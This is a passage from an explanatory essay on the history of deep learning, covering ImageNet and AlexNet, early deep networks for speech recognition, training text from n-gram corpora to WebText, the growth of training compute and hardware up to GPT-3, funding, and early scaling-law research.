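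By the same calculation, earlier collections were far too small for a network of this size. Caltech 101, which Li had built as a doctoral student, has about 9,000 images in 101 categories, so its labels carry around 60,000 bits, or one bit for every thousand parameters in AlexNet. The count is only a rough guide, because the design of a convolutional network already rules out many bad solutions. For example, the design assumes that a pattern useful in one corner of an image will also be useful in another.

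Even ImageNet was too small by this measure, so the team had to create more training examples from its photographs. They shrank every photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and trained on random patches of 224 × 224 pixels and their mirror images. By their count this made the training set 2,048 times larger, although the new examples were very similar to one another. They write that without the patches, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

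Their other main remedy was dropout. For each training example, the program set the output of each unit in two of the fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. A unit could then no longer depend on particular other units, so it had to learn features that were useful in combination with many different sets of them. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, and the extra computation would have been much harder to manage on a CPU.

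Researchers therefore needed both large datasets and graphics cards. A fast card would only have helped a large network memorise Caltech 101 sooner, and each ImageNet experiment would have taken months without a graphics card.

### Did the turn to deep learning depend on ImageNet?

Krizhevsky and colleagues call Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper. Olga Russakovsky, who helped run the contest, told Schwarz that "without the data, you can't get the results". They are probably right about recognising a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. LeCun had the basic network design in the 1990s, but nobody then could have collected a million suitable photographs at a reasonable price.

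However, deep networks had already succeeded on other data. Cireşan's team had won its contests on road signs and handwriting. Speech recognition is a stronger counterexample, because Hinton's own students had a breakthrough there three years before AlexNet.

DiMarco (2023), who ran computing for Toronto's computer science department, recalls its move to graphics processors in *Research Computing at Computer Science Toronto and the Rise of AI*. The department's machine learning group worked on CPUs until early 2009, when the department bought a Tesla, Nvidia's card for servers. A system with one Tesla cost many thousands of dollars, so the department could not buy many. It then tried gaming cards, starting with the GTX 280 and 285, which were cheap enough that researchers no longer had to compete for time. DiMarco puts the speed-up at 30 times over the department's multiprocessor machines.

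That year two of the students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, used the new hardware to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, written with Hinton, they trained a network on recordings of 462 speakers from TIMIT, a standard speech dataset. A program cut the sound into overlapping slices, each starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. The network received eleven slices at a time and gave the middle slice a probability for each of 183 labels, which represented the beginning, middle and end of 61 phones. A conventional decoder then found the most likely sequence.

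The best network got 23.0% of phones wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. One pass through the data in the final stage of training took about 13 minutes on a GPU. If DiMarco's factor of 30 applies here, a pass would have taken more than six hours on the old machines. The gain in accuracy was modest, but the method was new, and Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010), in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, soon reduced the error to 20.5%, the lowest published for the task until then.

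Speech researchers could label their data more easily than Li could. At one slice every 10 milliseconds, an hour of speech provides 360,000 examples, but a person only has to write down the words. An older recogniser can then match the recording to the transcript and work out which sound belongs to each slice, as Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*.

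The speech networks were deep belief networks, like the ones Raina and colleagues trained, and they also learned a good deal before any labels were used. Hinton and colleagues call this first stage generative pretraining. The second stage used labels to adjust the whole network. Pretraining gave the network a better starting point and reduced overfitting, so it was another way to cope with a shortage of labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues left pretraining out of AlexNet for simplicity, although they expected it to help.

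TIMIT is a small laboratory test, and success there did not guarantee success with ordinary speech. In January 2012, Dahl, Yu and colleagues extended the approach to large vocabularies in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. By the end of that year, researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported that deep networks worked well on five large-vocabulary tasks and beat the best existing systems by a wide margin on some of them. Three large companies had therefore found deep networks worthwhile for reasons unrelated to ImageNet.

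People who worked on images remained unconvinced by the speech results. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun because it used a neural network, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Recognising speech sounds more accurately did not address that objection. AlexNet beat the vision researchers' methods at classifying images, on a test set whose labels no entrant had seen. Within a year or two most of the field had switched to neural networks. Contest entries rose from 35 in 2010 to 172 in 2016, while the top-5 error fell from 28% to 3%.

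ImageNet was thus necessary for AlexNet but probably not for the wider turn to deep learning. Without it, companies would still have adopted deep networks for speech, and vision researchers would have followed once somebody had assembled enough photographs. How long that would have taken is uncertain. Li completed ImageNet against the advice of senior colleagues, which suggests that no rival was about to build a similar dataset.

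Some features of ImageNet that Li considered important turned out not to matter much. Li and Deng acknowledged in 2017 that relatively few projects had used the WordNet hierarchy, which Deng and colleagues had presented as one of the dataset's main strengths. Most researchers still trained on the million or so contest images and ignored the other 13 million. They wanted a large set of labelled pictures on which everyone could compare results.

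### Text that supplies its own answers

ImageNet needed workers because a photograph of a husky does not come with the word "husky" attached. A language model needs no such labels, because the next token is already there in the text. The sentence "The dog chased the ball" provides four exercises if each word is one token:

- after "The", the answer is "dog"
- after "The dog", the answer is "chased"
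- after "The dog chased", the answer is "the"
- after "The dog chased the", the answer is "ball"

GPT-2 predicts the next token at every position, so one full passage provides about a thousand training examples. Thomas estimates that its training text contained 10 billion tokens, which would supply about 700 times as many answers as ImageNet has labels.

The next word in a text is a less definite answer than an ImageNet label, because "The dog chased the" could continue with "cat" or "car" and the text gives only one of them. Over many similar sentences, the model lowers its loss by predicting each plausible word about as often as it occurs. To do this well it has to learn grammar, and learning facts also helps, since the word after "The capital of France is" is usually "Paris".

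The speech networks are a closer precedent for this than AlexNet is. OpenAI's first GPT paper, from 2018, was titled *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, and GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The speech networks learned one layer at a time and did not predict the next word, but like GPT, they were trained first on unlabelled data and used labels only afterwards, to adapt the network to a task.

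### From Google's word counts to WebText

People trained language models on raw text long before they used large neural networks for it. The usual method was the n-gram model, which counts sequences of words. To estimate how likely "mat" is after "sat on the", it divides two counts:

count("sat on the mat") ÷ count("sat on the")

The method fails when a sequence never occurs in the training text, which happens constantly. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ five-word sequences, far more than people have ever written. More text helps because it includes some of the missing sequences.

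*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes n-gram models that Google trained on up to two trillion tokens, most of them from the web. The models stored counts for as many as 300 billion sequences, and the translation system used them to choose the most fluent of several possible translations. For sequences missing from the training text, the team used a crude rule called "stupid backoff". If "sat on the mat" never occurs, the program drops "sat", divides the count of "on the mat" by the count of "on the", and multiplies the result by 0.4. Translations continued to improve as the team added text, much as Banko and Brill had found for a simpler language task in 2001.

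Two trillion tokens is about 200 times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-2. By 2007, then, at least one company had plenty of text to train such a model, which weakens the suggestion by a reader of Dynomight's essay that there was too little in the mid-2000s. But even that much text could achieve little without a better model. A five-word n-gram model uses only the previous four words to predict the next, so it can't keep to a subject for a whole paragraph, however much text it is trained on.

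Researchers outside Google could not use this text. In 2006 the company had released counts of word sequences up to five words long, taken from about a trillion words of web pages, but nobody could have reassembled the pages from those counts.

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a free collection of about 0.8 billion words of news. Like the ImageNet contest, it was meant to let researchers compare models on the same data. The paper measures models by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 50 does as well, on average, as one that gives the right word a one in 50 chance. The best n-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6, the best recurrent neural network had 51.3, and a combination of models reached 43.8.

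The Billion Word Benchmark was poorly suited to teaching a model to write because its sentences were in random order. A model could learn from it how a sentence continues, but not how an argument or a story does. In 2019, GPT-2 set new records on seven of the eight language modelling datasets OpenAI tested it on, without any extra training. The exception was the Billion Word Benchmark, and OpenAI blamed the shuffled sentences.

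Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation founded in 2007, copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) worked with more than nine billion pages, so a university group could by then work with amounts of text that only search companies had recently been able to handle. Much of that text was poor, though, because a raw crawl is full of menus, advertisements, spam and repeated passages.

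OpenAI avoided Common Crawl at first. It trained the original GPT on BooksCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 unpublished books. BooksCorpus was about as large as the Billion Word Benchmark, but it kept sentences in their original order.

For GPT-2, OpenAI wanted a larger and more varied dataset. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company built WebText from 45 million links, all taken from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. The researchers extracted the text, removed duplicates and left out Wikipedia because many tests of language models draw on it. The final dataset had 8 million pages.

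| Collection | Year of publication or use | Approximate size | Text in its original order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's text for translation | 2007 | Up to 2 trillion tokens | Yes, but the model used only five-word sequences |
| Billion Word Benchmark | 2013 | 0.8 billion words | Only within sentences |
| Common Crawl, as used by Buck and colleagues | 2014 | More than 9 billion pages | Yes |
| BooksCorpus | 2018 | 7,000 books | Yes |
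| WebText | 2019 | 10 billion tokens | Yes |

WebText relied on human judgement, but much less than ImageNet did. Li's team paid people to decide whether each photograph showed the right object. OpenAI needed only a rough sign that a page was worth reading, and Reddit's users had already provided one for their own reasons. OpenAI did not release the collection, but its published method was easy to follow, and Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen used it to build a close copy, OpenWebText, later in 2019.

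ImageNet supplied training data for AlexNet, but for language models it only helped demonstrate the value of scale. Krizhevsky and two colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". One of those colleagues, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. AlexNet gave people like him a reason to spend money on larger networks, but someone still had to test whether predicting text would justify the expense.

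### How much text is left

In 2019 OpenAI could be selective about its training text because it needed relatively little. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and accounts for the possibility of training on good text several times. WebText is about one thirty-thousandth of that size.

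Later models have used far more. Alibaba reported in 2025 training Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights, on about 36 trillion tokens. Some of that text came from other models, so the amount written by people is smaller. The full 36 trillion is about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If the largest training sets tripled in size every year, they would reach that estimate in about two years.

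Epoch AI similarly concluded in its 2025 study of how AI might develop by 2030 that there should be enough public human text for training sets to keep growing until at least 2027. Developers can extend that growth with private text or model-generated text, and they already use a good deal of the latter. The supply of human writing did not limit GPT-2 or its immediate successors, but it may start to limit new models in a few years.

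## How did training grow from two graphics cards to thousands of chips?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. The model has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens. With the exact parameter count, the formula for training compute gives:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

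AlexNet's two GTX 580 cards would need about 3,150 years to train GPT-3, even running at their theoretical peak of 1.58 teraflops each, a figure from the hardware database TechPowerUp. BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in about four months but would need 98 years for GPT-3 at its best sustained speed, and no other machine of 2005 was anywhere near fast enough either.

OpenAI used the V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak speed of 125 teraflops. At that speed, 10,000 of them would finish the training run in about three days, but large training runs never reach the peak. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that OpenAI measured 24.6 teraflops per chip, about 20% of peak. At that speed, 10,000 chips take 14.8 days.

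The number of chips is less certain than their speed. Patterson and colleagues do not include it among the figures OpenAI measured, and Brown and colleagues write only that they trained on "part of" a cluster Microsoft provided. With 5,000 chips, the run would have lasted about a month. Whatever the number, the run took about 148,000 chip-days, or 405 years on a single V100.

| | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-3 (2020) | Increase |
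|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000-fold |
| Speed per chip | At most 1.58 teraflops | 24.6 teraflops | At least 16-fold |
| Training time | Up to 6 days | 14.8 days | 2.5-fold |
| Training compute | At most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 190,000-fold |

The increase came mostly from using more chips. AlexNet's cards must have run below their peak speed, so the table understates how much faster each chip became. But even if they ran at only a tenth of that peak, speed per chip grew about 160-fold, while the number of chips grew 5,000-fold.

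### Chips designed for neural networks

The V100 owed most of its speed to its 640 "Tensor Cores", circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication (NVIDIA, 2017). In one clock cycle, a Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 grids of numbers and adds a third grid to the product, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An ordinary core on the chip does one of each. Without its Tensor Cores, the V100 peaks at 15.7 teraflops for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an eighth of its peak with them.

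The Tensor Cores save time by multiplying 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than 32-bit ones, but can add the products in 32 bits. This reduces the problem that Steinkraus and colleagues had in 2005, when an ATI card lost small corrections to rounding. In Nvidia's tests, the V100 multiplied matrices of 16-bit numbers more than nine times as fast as its predecessor, the P100, and matrices of 32-bit numbers at most 1.8 times as fast.

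Google had begun to design its own chips for neural networks, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and by 2021 it had built four generations of them. Patterson and colleagues compared how long eight chips of each kind took to train the same translation model, a transformer with 210 million parameters:

- P100: 3.5 days
- TPU v2: 0.81 days
- TPU v3: 0.44 days
- TPU v4: 0.25 days

The list shows how much a specialised design could gain over an ordinary graphics processor. It is not evidence that TPUs were better than the V100, because most of these researchers worked for Google and the P100 lacks the V100's Tensor Cores.

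Energy use per calculation also fell. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours. That is a third of what BlueGene/L would have needed to train GPT-2, although GPT-3 required roughly 300 times as much arithmetic.

Patterson and colleagues write that the growth of deep learning created an opportunity to build custom hardware. Cheap gaming cards had helped researchers show that neural networks were useful, and the demand that followed justified designing chips for these networks.

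### Dividing one model among many chips

At the end of 2015, training one network on even 16 graphics processors was rare, according to The Next Platform. It reported that Baidu's speech recognition team had gone from four to eight and then to 16. The team used gaming cards that cost about $1,000 each and got about 3 teraflops from each, around half the peak. At that speed, 16 cards would have needed about 200 years to train GPT-3.

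The simplest way to use more chips is to split the data. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then combine their calculated corrections so that all the copies stay identical. Programmers call this exchange an all-reduce, and Baidu's team wrote its own version because the existing software was too limited.

GPT-3 was too large to train only by splitting the data among chips. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 350 gigabytes, while a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. The batch size also limits the number of chips, because each needs at least one passage of text. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens in passages of 2,048, or about 1,560 passages, so splitting the data could have used at most about 1,560 chips.

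OpenAI therefore also had to split the model, both between layers and within each matrix multiplication. Brown and colleagues gave few details, but Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues explained both techniques in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) and published their software for anyone to use.

**Splitting the layers.** GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each of four chips could hold 24. Text passes through the first chip, then the second, and so on, like a car on an assembly line. If the whole batch moved together, three chips would always be idle. The program therefore cuts the batch into smaller pieces, and the first chip starts on the second piece as soon as it has passed on the first. Some idle time remains at the beginning and end of each batch, while the line fills and empties. As a share of the useful working time, it is:

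idle time = (*p* − 1) / *m*

where *p* is the number of chips in the line and *m* the number of pieces. With four chips and eight pieces, the idle time adds 3/8, or 37.5%, to the training time. With 64 pieces it adds less than 5%, but finding 64 pieces requires a larger batch or smaller pieces, and chips work less efficiently on small pieces.

Two chips can share the work of a layer by splitting its weight matrix. If the layer has two outputs, one chip holds the weights for output 1 and the other holds the weights for output 2. Both chips receive the same inputs and calculate their outputs at the same time. In the next layer, each chip holds only the weights that apply to the output it already has, so it can continue without waiting. Each chip then has only part of every sum, and the chips must add their parts together. A transformer layer needs two such exchanges in the forward pass and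 two in the backward pass, so GPT-3's 96 layers need 384 exchanges for every piece of the batch.

With so many exchanges, the connections between chips can limit training speed. According to NVIDIA (2018), a V100 reads its memory at 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's special links between chips in the same server carry up to 300 gigabytes per second, and the standard connection carries 32. Links between servers are slower still. In Narayanan and colleagues' cluster, each chip's network card carried 25 gigabytes per second.

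They found it best to split matrices only among the eight chips inside a server, where the links are fastest. They split layers between servers, because a chip then only has to pass its results to the next in line. Splitting the data requires one large exchange per batch, which also suits slower links. For a model with 146 billion parameters, they divided each matrix among eight chips and the layers among eight servers, and ran 24 copies of this arrangement, using 8 × 8 × 24 = 1,536 chips.

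Narayanan and colleagues compared this combination with ZeRO-3, a Microsoft method that spreads the parameters over all the chips and sends them between chips as needed. Their estimates are for a model of GPT-3's size on the A100, the successor to the V100.

| Number of A100 chips | Days with ZeRO-3 | Days with the combined method |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 | 84 |
| 768 | 74 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 74 | 23 |

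With ZeRO-3, the second doubling of the number of chips saved no time. Narayanan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to traffic between servers. They were testing their own method against a competitor, and they acknowledge that ZeRO-3 might do better combined with matrix splitting. Still, the table shows why 10,000 separate graphics cards are not equivalent to a cluster of 10,000. A laboratory also needed fast links between the cards and engineers who knew how to divide the work, which few people did in early 2020.

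### Renting instead of buying

A training run like GPT-3's needs thousands of chips for a few weeks. A laboratory that bought them would have to pay up front and then find other work for them, while a cloud company can rent the same chips to another customer the following month. Patterson and colleagues point out that people around the world can rent efficient data centres from Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that three of these companies also rent out chips they designed themselves.

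Renting let newcomers measure training speed on hundreds of chips without owning any. For *TeraPipe*, the university researchers Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) rented 48 machines from Amazon, each with eight V100s, to test a faster way of splitting GPT-3-sized models. But at the speed OpenAI measured, those 384 chips would have needed more than a year to train GPT-3 in full.

It also made laboratories dependent on a few large companies, some of them competitors. Google, for example, rented out TPUs and trained large language models itself. A cluster of 10,000 closely linked chips was not an ordinary cloud product in 2020, so a company had to agree to build one.

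OpenAI had expected this problem. It started as a non-profit in 2015 and says it raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Early in 2017 its leaders concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would require billions of dollars a year. Their work on the video game Dota had needed far more compute than they expected. In emails that OpenAI later published, Musk asked in June 2017 for the cheapest way to make sure compute was "not a constraint". A month later Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, but that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI.

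OpenAI published these emails during a legal dispute with Musk, and it chose ones that supported its case for becoming a business. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them with others that came out through the court. The selection may exaggerate how far everyone agreed, but the dates show that OpenAI's leaders were planning for enormous computing bills a year before the first GPT and three years before the company published its scaling laws.

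In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised* (2019) explains that the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told the magazine that AGI was "actually a really expensive endeavor" because of the computing it required. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors and more than 285,000 CPU cores. Patterson and colleagues give the same number of graphics processors for GPT-3.

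Smaller groups sometimes got compute for free. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers that wanted to reproduce GPT-3, first used TPUs that Google lent to researchers for free, but these were not enough. CoreWeave, a company that was just starting a cloud business, then gave the group free use of its graphics processors. In return, CoreWeave got its hardware tested and learned what customers would need to train large models. In February 2022, EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with roughly 30% of the compute used for GPT-3. French research agencies gave about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer to BLOOM, a language model project that the company Hugging Face organised with academic partners. Both models appeared about two years after GPT-3.

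### How fast training compute grew

GPT-3 was part of a longer trend in training compute. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted lines to the estimates on a logarithmic scale.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
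| 2010 to 2022 | Regular scale | 6 months | 4 to 9 months |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large scale | 10 months | 8 to 17 months |

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved, which suggests that researchers' budgets stayed roughly constant. After that it grew much faster than chips improved, so people must have been using more chips or running them for longer. From late 2015, large companies trained a group of systems that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. The first was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat professional players at the board game Go.

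The break in 2015 is the least certain of these findings. The main analysis includes only 16 large-scale systems, which Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition, justifying the choice afterwards with a statistical rule. Among systems that set a new record for compute, the team found that growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

Earlier estimates varied even more. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated from 15 systems that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Alex Lyzhov added seven later systems and argued in 2021 that growth had almost stopped, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest system of 2017. With so few systems, one exceptional project can change the result. The acceleration around 2010 is much better supported, since it hardly depends on which systems the team included or the year it chose for the break.

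From AlexNet to GPT-3, training compute doubled about every five months. At the pre-2010 pace, the same increase would have taken until the early 2040s.

Training compute has continued to grow. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, about eight times as much as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

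### What GPT-3 cost, and who could have paid

OpenAI has not published the cost of GPT-3. The researcher Ben Cottier's best estimate is that the final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval from $5 million to $33 million. Based on Patterson and colleagues' figures, that is about $3.40 per hour for each chip. Cottier estimates that all the computing in the project, including trial runs and failures, cost $49 million, with an interval from $15 million to $130 million. The larger figure is a better guide to what a competitor would have needed to spend, because nobody could have expected to get such a model right the first time.

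After training, OpenAI discovered that a bug had left parts of some test questions in the training text. Brown and colleagues write that retraining the model was not feasible because of the cost, so they measured the effect of the overlap and excluded the worst-affected tests.

University groups could not have paid $49 million. That sum was more than a third of all the donations OpenAI had ever received as a non-profit. Without Microsoft or a similar partner, OpenAI probably could not have trained GPT-3 in 2020.

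But $49 million was a small sum for the largest technology companies, and Google already had the machines. In December 2019 it trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on 1,024 TPUs for 30 days. According to Patterson and colleagues, this took 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a third of GPT-3's total. At the same speed, those chips could have done GPT-3's arithmetic in about 12 weeks. Google could therefore have paid for a model of that size before OpenAI announced one, but it had used its compute to train a much smaller model for longer.

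## What did Baidu measure in 2017, and who had seen it before?

In December 2017, nine researchers at Baidu published measurements that made it possible to forecast how much better a new model would be before spending millions of dollars to train it. For *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on increasing amounts of data in four fields, including language modelling, and found that errors fell along a power law in all four. Other researchers had drawn similar curves since the early 1990s, and some Baidu staff had noticed the pattern in speech recognition about three years earlier.

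### Learning curves in the 1990s

A learning curve shows how a program's error falls as its training data grows. Coin tossing gives a simple example. Suppose a program estimates the chance of heads by counting past tosses of a fair coin. After 100 tosses its estimate is off by about 4 percentage points on average, and after 400 tosses by about 2. Four times the data halves the error, so the error follows a power law with an exponent of −0.5:

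error = *a* × *m*^−0.5

Here *m* is the number of examples and *a* is a constant. An exponent closer to zero means a flatter curve and slower learning.

Theorists worked out exponents for more complicated learners. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, studied machines that learn to make decisions from examples. They found four cases:

- If the examples contain no errors and only one setting of the parameters is right, the exponent is −1.
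- If the examples contain no errors and a whole range of settings is right, it is −2.
- If the examples are noisy and the machine always answers the same question in the same way, it is −0.5.
- If the examples are noisy and the machine's own answers are partly random, the error falls with an exponent of −1 towards a floor above zero.

In *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), Amari proved that for yes-or-no decisions learned from error-free examples, a measure similar to a language model's loss falls in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, whatever the machine's design. The phrase "scaling laws" also dates from this period. In *Scaling laws in learning of classification tasks* (1993), Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky calculated how many examples a simple classifier needs to tell clusters of points apart. The number falls with the square of the distance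 between clusters under one learning rule and with the fourth power under another.

Engineers at Bell Labs used learning curves to save computer time. They had modified LeNet, Yann LeCun's network for reading handwritten digits, and would have needed three weeks to train the new version on all 60,000 of their digits. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, described how they decided whether this was worthwhile. They trained the network on smaller sets of up to 12,000 digits and recorded its error both on the digits it had trained on and on new ones. As the training set grows, the first error rises, because the network can no longer memorise everything, and the second falls. In the simplest version of their model, the two approach the same floor *a* at the same rate:

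error on new digits = *a* + *b* / *m*^α

error on training digits = *a* − *b* / *m*^α

Adding the two equations gives 2*a*, so a network that misreads 6% of new digits and 2% of its training digits should level off at about 4%. Subtracting them gives 2*b* / *m*^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope gives the exponent. From three measurements, the team predicted that the new network would make fewer than half as many errors as the old one when trained on all 60,000 digits. The result of the full training agreed well with the prediction.

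Cortes and colleagues measured exponents between −0.5 and −1, as expected from theory. But harder tasks had exponents closer to zero, which no theory explained. Cortes and colleagues also warned that learning curves can cross, so the best network at 10,000 examples may not be the best at 60,000. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, fitted the same kind of curve to decision trees rather than neural networks, and used it to estimate how much data a given error rate would require.

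### A billion words for a grammar checker

At Microsoft, Michele Banko and Eric Brill wanted to build a better grammar checker in limited time. Before trying expensive new methods, they tried giving existing ones far more text. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes how they tested this on the task of picking the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". The text itself supplied the right answers, as it does in next-word prediction.

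They trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times as much text as anyone had used for this task. All four were still improving at a billion. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. If the errors followed a power law between those two points, the exponents were about −0.16 and −0.09, so each tenfold increase in text removed roughly 31% of the errors in the first case and 19% in the second. The theorists had predicted much steeper curves.

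Banko and Brill found that letting several learners vote improved accuracy when the training set was small, but barely helped beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. They suggested that researchers spend more effort on enlarging their training sets and less on comparing methods on small ones.

### Speech recognition at Baidu

Andrew Ng, who worked on the large networks at Google and Stanford, became convinced of the value of scale around 2010. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter from the end of 2024, he recalls that Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, advised him in about 2008 to invent algorithms instead of scaling up. Small experiments at Stanford persuaded him otherwise. A diagram by two of his colleagues showed that several kinds of model became more accurate as they grew, and Ng calls it the main reason he pushed to start Google's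 deep learning team. He later moved to Baidu, which gave him a $100 million AI budget, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025).

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later led research at OpenAI and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined Ng's group in November 2014. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that he was new to the field and wondered what would happen if the group made its speech recognition network larger and gave it more data. The models kept getting better. Amodei says he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", and at first he thought the pattern might be unique to speech.

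Baidu described the speech system the following year in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015). Its network replaced a chain of hand-built components and could learn either English or Mandarin. The team's software ran seven times as fast as their previous system, so experiments that had taken weeks took days. According to Hestness and colleagues, the team also trained a network with 68 million parameters on different amounts of speech, and its word errors fell along a power law as the amount grew. This is better evidence than Amodei's recollection ten years later, but it covers only the effect of data on a network of fixed size.

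Greg Diamos, who worked on both *Deep Speech 2* and the 2017 paper, tells the story differently. In Nutanix's podcast *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024; transcript hosted by Connected Social Media), he credits Jesse Engel, a materials scientist in the group who systematically varied every setting of the speech system. One of Engel's plots showed that a simple equation could describe how accuracy depended on the amount of data and the size of the network. Engel and Amodei both co-wrote *Deep Speech 2*, so each may have noticed the pattern in the same work.

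In an interview with AIwire (2016), Diamos said that faster training had so far led to better speech recognition. He hoped that within two decades someone would build a 300-watt processor that could train networks at 10 petaflops (10,000 trillion operations per second), 80 times the peak speed of the V100 chips that later trained GPT-3. By then Diamos had taken over a group of about 40 researchers, and he asked them to test whether Engel's pattern was real. He recalls that they spent about a year trying to disprove it and could not.

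### A logarithm or a power law?

In July 2017, while that work was under way, researchers at Google reported a similar result for images. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used JFT-300M, an internal collection of 300 million images, about 20 times the size of ImageNet. The researchers trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of these images and then adapted the networks to find objects in other photographs. They concluded that performance "grows logarithmically" with the amount of data.

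On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. On a power law, it removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 44% when the training set grows from 10 million images to 100 million. At a billion images, accuracy would reach 48% on the logarithmic curve and 47.7% on the power law. Google's largest training set was only 30 times its smallest, too narrow a range to tell the two curves apart. The logarithmic curve must fail over a wide enough range, because it eventually predicts an accuracy above 100%.

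Few groups could have checked the results. Training on the full collection took two months on 50 Nvidia K80 processors, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). The survey also reports that about a fifth of the labels were wrong and that, in all the studies it covers, the networks seemed too small to benefit fully from so many images.

### How Baidu ran the experiments

Hestness and colleagues knew that a network can stop improving because it is too small, which would hide the effect of more data. They therefore looked for the best size of network for each amount of data, in these steps:

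1. Choose a leading network design and a large dataset, and shuffle the data.
2. Take samples of increasing size, each about twice the one before: 0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on.
3. Set aside some data that no network trains on, and use it to score every network.
4. Train networks of many sizes on the smallest sample and keep the best.
5. Estimate how much larger the network should be for the next sample, train several of about that size, keep the best, and repeat.

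The speech recognition results show why the last two steps were needed. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours. In translation, networks of fixed size improved quickly at first, with exponents of −0.30 to −0.36, but were approaching a limit. The curve through the best network for each amount of data was much flatter, with an exponent of −0.128, but continued for longer.

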